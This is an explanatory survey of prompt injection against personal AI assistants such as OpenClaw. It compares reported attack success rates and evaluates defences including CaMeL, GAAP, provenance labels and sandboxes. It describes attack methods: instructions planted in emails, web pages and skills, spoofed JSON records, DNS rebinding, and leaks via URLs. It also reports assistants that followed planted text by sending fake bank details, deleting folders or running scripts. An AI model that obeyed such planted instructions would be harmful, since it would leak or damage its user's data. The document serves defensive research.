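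SecAlign's developers trained it for text tasks, not for guarding a secret while using tools. The result matters for a personal assistant, though it doesn't discredit the developers' own tests. Training on example attacks teaches a model to resist similar attacks, and Rahman and Kim's pages had little in common with SecAlign's training examples. A high separation score could mislead a developer in the same way, because it also comes from a fixed set of requests.

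### Attackers who keep trying

Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injection and reports test results in system cards, the documents developers publish about tests of a new model. Some of these tests use adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's success rate, as the table shows. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the general tests.

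| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

If attempts were independent, an attack with success rate *p* would succeed at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 4.5, a rate of 4.7% would give 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports actual figures of 33.6% and 63%. The shortfall suggests that attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others. A user in a situation where they succeed quickly is therefore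 in more danger than the average implies.

The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but that attackers eventually succeeded in 78.6% of cases when it controlled a graphical interface. Extra safeguards reduced this to 57.1%. The percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the test may have been quite small.

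Comparing attack success rates between system cards is risky. In coding, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The newer model may be more vulnerable, or Gray Swan's automated attacker may have become stronger.

A shared test allows a fairer comparison. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) includes an extract with results from Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. The rate was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly better than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from any company other than Anthropic. An outside company designed the test, but the figures come from Anthropic's own card, and Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its models came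 first.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions, so progress on these tests does not guarantee progress everywhere. Anthropic has since released two more models, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

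### A public challenge with no winner

Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. He reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026) that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails and none succeeded. His only special protection was a few lines in the prompt telling the assistant never to reveal the file, run commands or send data out because of an email.

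No successes in 6,000 attempts does not mean that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / 6,000 ≈ 3 / 6,000 = 0.05%

The simple 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore one in 2,000 attempts, assuming that the 6,000 attempts were independent and that the assistant behaved the same way throughout.

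The attempts were not independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and most of these would probably have succeeded or failed together. If each person's emails counted as one attempt, the bound would be 3/2,000, or 0.15%. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that it was probably facing a security exercise. If only the first 500 emails tested an assistant that had not been alerted, the bound rises to 0.6%. At first the assistant also processed emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks made it more likely to treat the rest of a batch as attacks. Irarrázaval later gave each email a fresh context.

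Most attackers also learned nothing from a failed attempt and could not adapt the next one, because Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply in order to save money. It was still able to reply, and persuading it to do so was part of the challenge. He considers an exchange of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 separate attempts, and would let the assistant reply to everyone if he had unlimited credit.

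Finally, the challenge tested one model and one goal, and the prompt had a rule naming the file that the attackers wanted. Ruth's vault has no comparable rule for every private sentence. The same model in the same program followed planted instructions in 17% of the tasks set by Niu and colleagues, where the attacker's goal was often to change a decision and the user had asked for the document. Both results can be correct, because Opus 4.6 was very good at refusing strangers who asked for a named secret but much less good at noticing someone else's instructions in a document it had to rely on.

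### Small rates and many documents

Even a low success rate becomes a serious risk if an assistant reads enough hostile text. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 0.1% per hostile document gives a 9.5% chance of at least one success after 100 documents and about 63% after 1,000. At 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, the chance would be 86% after 1,000.

The calculation counts only hostile documents, and most people's assistants may read few of them. In their crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight web pages per million. An assistant that read 10,000 random pages a year would encounter such a page about once in 12 years, and the instructions would probably be a prank or a notice to bots. A determined attacker raises the estimate, because he can send Ruth a new document every week or put many instructions in one document.

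An attacker with no particular target has even better odds. If he emails one hostile document to a million assistants and 0.1% of them obey it, he gets about 1,000 victims, even though each recipient's risk is small.

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate the risk. If Ruth's assistant reliably recognises a certain trick, an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. But if a page works every time, the attacker needs to send only that page. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that one wording in 1,000 always succeeds and the rest always fail. An attacker who finds that wording would succeed every time, as would anyone he shares it with.

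### Local and hosted models

Some experimental evidence supports OpenClaw's warning about small local models. Rahman and Kim gave the same tests to four small models they ran locally and two that OpenAI hosts.

| Model | Run | Blunt instructions | Disguised as part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Hosted | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Hosted | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Locally | 10.0% | 62.5% |
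| Llama 3.1 8B | Locally | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Locally | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Locally | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The largest hosted model resisted blunt instructions best, and three of the four local models did clearly worse than it against disguised instructions. But GPT-4o mini, which is also hosted, did no better than the local model Qwen, so hosting alone did not make a model more resistant. The researchers treat Mistral's result as an anomaly.

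Robert Triggs's informal test for Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) had similar results. He had OpenClaw summarise his unread emails, then sent it emails containing other requests. With a local 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the assistant emailed him a fake bank statement, deleted a folder and ran a script from the internet. The hosted GPT-4o mini also sent the bank details and ran commands. GPT-5 nano asked for confirmation first, which stopped the attack.

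A careful choice of local model can narrow the gap. In the web-search test by Rall and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run on a powerful home computer, leaked the secret in 1.0% of attempts, while the hosted Grok 4 leaked it in 72.4%. Those attacks were blunt, however, and nobody in these studies tried the disguised ones on gpt-oss-20b. A model run at home also lacks the provider's filters, which may be what protected ChatGPT.

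GPT-5 nano read the fake financial documents before asking for confirmation, so their contents went to OpenAI even though the attacker got nothing. With the local model, nothing went to OpenAI, but the attacker got the bank statement. For Ruth, a local model would make most sense in an assistant that can't browse, send messages or load outside images, because the model is worse at resisting planted text and these limits would leave fewer ways for her diary to leak.

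### Whether the remaining risk is tolerable

The case for optimism is that the rates have fallen quickly. VentureBeat reported a 31% attack success rate against Opus 4.8's browser agent before safeguards, in a test by professional attackers across 129 web environments. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successes across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because Anthropic's claim concerns its own software, which normally adds safeguards. Even so, with no successes in 129 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the success rate in such scenarios is about 2.3%.

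Irarrázaval began his challenge expecting injection to be much easier and ended it "considerably more optimistic", though he still wouldn't give an agent arbitrary permissions. Criminals can also persuade people instead of hijacking a model, which is how the REF6598 attackers got into their targets' computers. Many thieves will prefer persuasion if hijacking a model takes hundreds of attempts. On this view, injection is becoming a risk like phishing, which people live with because the losses are bearable and email is so useful.

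On a pessimistic view, falling averages are a poor guide to the next attack. GPT-4o's perfect score against ten kinds of blunt instruction might also have looked like a solution, but it did not hold when Rahman and Kim rewrote the instructions. A test can include only the wordings its makers thought of, and an attacker will look for others. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

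Ordinary attacks on the best hosted models now fail almost every time, as the optimists argue, but the pessimists have the better evidence about weaker models and about patient attackers who target a particular person. Whether a success rate is tolerable also depends on how much harm one success does. A 0.2% chance that a planted instruction spoils a summary of restaurant reviews would hardly bother anyone, but the same chance of revealing Ruth's diagnosis to her future employer is more serious because she could not undo the disclosure.

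## Tests of defences built around the model

Developers who expect some planted instructions to succeed can limit what a misled model can do by surrounding it with programs that control which data it receives, which tools it can use and where its output may go. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer. An operating system checks every request to open a file or a network connection and refuses any that exceeds the user's permissions, even if somebody has tricked the user into making it.

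### A request with labels

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to "compare my salary notes with market pay online". The program around the model can give each item a secrecy label, which lists who may read it, and a provenance label, which lists who could have written it.

| Item | Who may read it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's request | Ruth | Ruth |
| Salary note | Ruth and her colleague | Her colleague, or anyone using his account |
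| Diary entry about savings | Ruth | Ruth |
| Recruiter's PDF | Ruth and the recruiter | The recruiter |
| Web page on market pay | Anyone | Its publisher and contributors |

If the model is remote, Ruth must also accept its provider as a reader of everything the model receives.

When the assistant combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result, and anyone who could have written either could have influenced it:

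readers(*a* + *b*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

sources(*a* + *b*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

Ruth and her colleague may therefore read a comparison of the salary note with the web page, and both the colleague and the publisher could have influenced that comparison. If the assistant adds the diary entry, only Ruth may read the result.

The search query is the hardest step. Ruth's request doesn't name her job, so the assistant has to take the job title from the salary note, which the search provider may not read. A system that allowed no exceptions would stop here. A more useful one would respond in different ways to different queries:

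- It blocks a query that contains the salary figures or the employer's name, because the search doesn't need them.
- It generalises the rest to a region and a job title from a standard list. A choice from 1,000 titles reveals no more than a three-digit number would, whereas free text could contain the whole note.
- It asks Ruth to approve the exact query, because even a job title discloses something about her.

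The system can then open the first few results in order. If a model chose the pages after reading the note, its choices could leak information, as they did in Paul's attack on Claude. Once the model has read both the note and a stranger's page, the system must block any new web address the model writes.

Ruth is allowed to read the finished comparison, so the client can display it with remote images blocked. If she saves it in her vault, the program should keep the publisher on its provenance label, or later searches will treat it as her own writing. If she wants to email it to the recruiter, the system should ask her first, because he is not one of the comparison's permitted readers.

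None of these checks can detect a false pay figure, which could mislead Ruth without leaking anything.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a defence that Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses labels of this kind and keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns the information the program asks for. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results in variables. The privileged model doesn't receive the contents of those variables.

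For Ruth's request, the program might take these steps:

1. Find the salary note.
2. Have the quarantined model extract a job title and a pay band from it.
3. Search the web for pay in that job.
4. Have the quarantined model extract the typical pay from the results.
5. Show Ruth the difference.

If a pay website contains an instruction to email the diary to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send email. The planted text may change the pay figure in step 4, but it can't add a step to the program.

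A fixed plan alone does not protect the data. If somebody has planted text in the salary note, the quarantined model might return the pay band instead of the job title, and step 3 would send it to the search provider. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. A simple policy would also refuse the genuine job title, since it comes from the same note, so somebody has to write an exception that lets the title through.

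*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, fix the possible sequences of tool calls, but untrusted text can still determine which branch of the program runs. For example, Ruth might tell her assistant to accept a job offer unless it is below market pay. A false figure in untrusted text could then make the assistant accept an offer it should have declined.

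The guarantee holds only if the request is trustworthy, so it doesn't apply if Ruth pastes the recruiter's text into her question. Protecting the data also depends on accurate labels and well-chosen policies.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom had worked on CaMeL, tested the system without any policies. They adapted AgentDojo by dividing its tools among specialised agents and a coordinating agent, and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. With GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

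The attacks that still succeeded all occurred where one agent passed text to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, which contained a planted instruction from the database, into its request to the agent that sends messages. Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and planned an extra step that emailed the data to an attacker.

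The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. No attack then succeeded on any model. With 949 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of attacks like these is 0.4% per model. However, the attacks came from a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 had resisted all of them without CaMeL. The interpreter enforces the separation whatever the text contains, which is a better reason to trust the fix than these results.

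On 112 workplace tasks from another test, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks the agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so the researchers had to describe each tool's output format in advance. They set no policies, so these figures don't account for tasks that a policy would block or questions the user would have to answer.

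### False data in a correct plan

An attacker can also mislead an assistant without giving it an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, disguised untrusted text as trusted data. An email tool, for example, returns each message as a record with separate fields for the sender and the body. The attacker writes a body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with a false sender. An ordinary program would treat all of this as part of the body, because the tool has marked the attacker's quotation marks as plain text, but models often mistake them for real boundaries. Across six models, these attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on records in JSON, a common data format.

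A page in Ruth's vault could use the same method to imitate a second search result, including the path of a file in her diary folder. A provenance label that the model reads as text would then be as easy to fake as the rest of the page. The surrounding program has to store the label separately and rely on that copy.

Choi and colleagues added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tested them on an agent running GPT-5.2. Without extra defences, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of ordinary planted instructions. A filter trained to find injected instructions caught none of the 108.

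A strict version of CaMeL stopped all the attacks. Its policies covered the final answer as well as tool calls, and it tracked cases in which an untrusted value determined which branch of the code ran. Every other defence, including CaMeL without policies, let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of them. The researchers warn that tracking data this closely often makes agents less useful, especially with long, unstructured text such as web pages. Much of what people clip into their notes is text of this kind.

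### Permission for each disclosure

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system designed to control where private data goes, whatever the model has read and even if an attacker controls it completely.

The model writes a plan in a simple language that has only tool calls and conditions. The plan refers to private items by name, such as "date of birth", and GAAP fills in the values when the plan runs. Data from a file carries a label with the file's path. Before each tool call, GAAP works out which private items the call would disclose and to whom, then checks whether the user has already decided on each disclosure. If not, it pauses and asks. For Ruth's search, it would ask whether the contents of her salary note may go to the search provider. GAAP stores her answer for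 later tasks unless she allows the disclosure just once.

GAAP also tracks less direct leaks. Suppose Ruth gave an airline her passport number last month. GAAP logs such disclosures, so it labels the airline's later replies as possibly containing the number and asks Ruth before the assistant forwards one to a friend.

A tool call can also leak information just by happening. A hostile plan might open one web page if Ruth has epilepsy and another if she doesn't. GAAP finds every step that depends on that check and adds the diary's label to it, so neither page can open without her permission. If GAAP blocks a call, the rest of the plan continues, because a halt could also reveal information to an attacker.

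Unlike CaMeL, GAAP lets the model read some results and write a new plan. Every call in the new plan carries the labels of whatever the model has read. In an attack like Paul's, each request for a page on the attacker's site would carry the label of the user's memory.

GAAP guarantees that the attacker learns no private data except what the user has authorised for a recipient under his control. This holds even if he can read the model's input and write its output. The guarantee has several conditions:

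- Users must keep private data out of their prompts, which GAAP treats as public.
- Someone must correctly describe who receives the data from each tool. Without such a description, GAAP assumes the worst and asks very broad questions.
- Users must answer its questions carefully.

A permission covers an item and a recipient but not a purpose. If Ruth permanently allows her salary note to go to the search provider, planted text could later make the assistant put the entire note in a query. Allowing each disclosure only once would prevent this, but she would have to answer more questions. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so a misled assistant could still delete notes or give Ruth false advice.

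Stanley and colleagues tested seven attacks on 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. GAAP blocked every attack. Against an unprotected agent, all seven succeeded on at least some tasks. Five also succeeded on some tasks when a second model had to approve the agent's tool calls, and five did against Conseca, a defence in which an isolated model writes the rules for tool calls. Some attacks could apply to only a few tasks. One required the user to be making a purchase, which happened in 10% of the tests. The test is small, but it is mainly useful for checking that GAAP works as designed.

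GAAP slightly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. It did about as well as the unprotected agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more unexpected steps. It also failed two more of the researchers' own 20 tasks than the unprotected agent did. On the two public benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user would approve every disclosure, so those results measure the effect of planning ahead but not the effect of users refusing disclosures.

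Some failures occurred because the planning model wrote instructions before seeing the results. In one task, it instructed the quarantined model to find the latest email about resetting a password. The quarantined model chose an email from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan relied on that email.

The defence had a larger effect on speed and cost. The protected agent took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent. Across both benchmarks, the cost per task rose from about $0.18 to $0.51.

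Across 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, or 3.8 if it didn't store the answers. Eighty of those tasks were variations on the other 20, so stored answers probably helped more than they would in ordinary use. At 1.5 questions per task, someone who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day has to answer 30 questions a day, and if they approve them all out of habit, they authorise any leak that follows.

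CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than GAAP. It produced 1.01 million output tokens on them, compared with 0.04 million for the unprotected agent, so it was probably much slower. However, CaMeL ran on an older model. According to Stanley and colleagues, who did not repeat the test, AgentDyn's developers reported that CaMeL completed none of their tasks.

### Isolation between users, skills and memory

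CaMeL and GAAP are research systems, but in May 2026 Pirch and colleagues examined how well users, skills and memory are kept apart in four agents that people already use. They tested OpenClaw, its restricted variant NemoClaw, and two similar programs: IronClaw, which prioritises security, and Nanobot, which has a deliberately small code base.

The attacker was either a person who could send the agent messages or the author of a malicious skill. The researchers ran each agent on a separate virtual machine, which they reset before every test. They also monitored the operating system directly, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own report of its actions. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

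| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user reads another's secret | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| One user changes another's data | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| One user lists the other users' accounts | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| One skill reads another's private file | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
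| A skill overwrites the memory files | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |

All four agents combine the results of different tools in a single input to the model, whereas an operating system gives each running program its own section of memory.

OpenClaw's guidance advises people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways, so the attacks between users confirm a limit that its developers had acknowledged. These attacks matter little to Ruth, who doesn't share her assistant. The attacks by skills matter more to her, because a skill she installed to format references could rewrite what the assistant remembers about her.

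With an open-weight Qwen model, all 16 attacks in the study worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot. With GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 worked on OpenClaw, but six of the seven still worked on IronClaw. The researchers conclude that the choice of model hardly affects many of the attacks, which fits their IronClaw results better than their OpenClaw results. However, they did not rework most of the attacks that GPT-5.5 resisted, so a persistent attacker might do better. They told the developers of all four agents about the weaknesses but reported no fixes.

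### Simpler measures

Users and developers can also cut some of an assistant's connections without tracking every value. The table shows which of Willison's three conditions for data theft (private data, untrusted content and external communication) each measure removes.

| Measure | Condition removed | What Ruth loses | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes for trusted and imported text | Untrusted content, when she searches only her own notes | Answers that draw on both | Leaks through the web; attacks through misfiled text |
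| No web access while private notes are loaded | External communication through the web | Comparisons with current information | Leaks through email or chat |
| Blocked remote images | One route for external communication | Online pictures in answers | Leaks through links, searches and tools |
| Read-only access | None completely; it closes routes through shared files | Help with writing and filing notes | Leaks through the web |
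| Restricted outgoing connections | External communication, if the permitted sites are safe | Most of the open web | Leaks through permitted sites |
| Sandbox | Access to private data outside the sandbox | Help with other files and programs | Theft of anything inside, if it has a way out |

All of these defences still allow false answers. Separate indexes reduce that danger most, because a search of Ruth's own notes can't return the recruiter's PDF. But her colleague still edits the salary note, so the note belongs with the imported text. To compare it with market pay, Ruth would have to find her job title in one session and type it into another that has web access.

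A ban on web access has to last for the whole session. If the assistant reads the diary and Ruth then turns the web back on, the diary is still in the model's input. A memory file can carry the same information into the next session, so the ban has to cover that session too, unless the assistant stores nothing from private sessions.

Read-only access helps prevent leaks. Planted text could lead an assistant with write access to copy a line from the diary into the salary note, and the next sync would deliver it to the colleague. Read-only access prevents this. If it also covers the program's settings, scripts and memory files, it prevents lasting changes like those Zenity and Walsh made to OpenClaw, but the assistant then can't remember anything new between sessions.

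The table's entries are based on which connections each measure cuts, but Pirch and colleagues also tested two of the measures. They tried five attacks on files and settings that a sandbox should protect. All five succeeded on OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, and none succeeded on Nanobot with its sandbox turned on. One succeeded on IronClaw and one on NemoClaw because of small gaps in their protection.

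Limits on outgoing connections were less complete. NemoClaw was the only agent that refused to open an arbitrary web address, but it still sent a message to a stranger when the attacker asked. A developer has to restrict web requests, email, chat and commands, because an attacker can use any one of them to get data out. Even then, as EchoLeak showed, a permitted site may pass data on to an attacker.

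### Safeguards in Obsidian plugins

Vault Intelligence's *Security and Robustness in Obsidian AI Plugins* describes how an Obsidian plugin applies some of these ideas. Its descriptions are the developer's claims, not the results of independent tests.

Before the assistant changes a note, the plugin shows the user the proposed text as raw text. An attacker could otherwise use formatting to hide part of the edit from the user approving it. A raw display should also keep images from loading, which would have prevented the leak in Notion AI. It does not reveal zero-width characters, and it helps only users who read the text before approving it.

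The plugin also fingerprints the settings for each MCP server by calculating a short code from the command that starts the server, the command's arguments and its environment variables. If any of these change, the code no longer matches the one the user approved, and the plugin won't start the server until the user has reviewed the change. This addresses the danger of settings that arrive through sync, which the REF6598 attackers exploited. But the fingerprint, as described, doesn't cover the program that the command runs, so an attacker could rewrite a script used by an approved command, such as search.py, without changing the fingerprint.

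By default, the plugin blocks web requests to the user's own computer and private network. Without this block, planted text could lead the assistant to send requests to other programs on them, such as a local notes server. An attacker might try to get around the block by making a site's name point to a public address during the check and then to the user's own computer (127.0.0.1). The plugin therefore requires encrypted connections, which would fail unless the local program had a valid certificate for the attacker's site. The block does not cover the attacker's public site, so the assistant could still send a line from the diary there as part of an ordinary web address.

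Gryphon, a plugin made by Polleo.ai, asks for approval before the assistant saves web text in the vault, even if the user has turned off routine confirmations. Polleo.ai claims in *The Second Dimension* that this step stops indirect prompt injection. That claim is too strong, because planted text can affect the assistant as soon as it reads the page, and the user may approve text without noticing a hidden instruction in it. The approval step would still be a good time to record where the text came from.

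### The loss of usefulness

People install these assistants to combine their notes with other sources and act on the results, and strict separation prevents both. In Ruth's salary comparison, for example, if she has to find her job title in one session and search the web in another, she might as well do the search herself. Users who find the restrictions tiresome may also turn them off, leaving themselves with no protection.

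The usual reply is that most tasks don't need every connection at once. An assistant can summarise a diary without using the web, or research a company without reading the diary. When a task needs both, the system has to intervene only where private data would reach a new recipient. Ruth's comparison could go ahead after one question about a short search query. GAAP's results support this reply. It completed nearly as many tasks as the unprotected agent, although each took almost seven times as long.

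Better models may reduce the loss, but the evidence is mixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL caused a smaller loss with the strongest models than with the others. Stanley and colleagues, however, found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5, so they used GPT-5.

The reply is weakest for tasks where the assistant has to read the notes to learn what to do next. If Ruth asks her assistant to work through a to-do list, CaMeL's privileged model can't plan the work without reading the list. GAAP lets the model read it, but doesn't guarantee that Ruth wanted every task on the list done. For such requests, she can confirm each action herself or give the assistant only tools whose effects she can undo.
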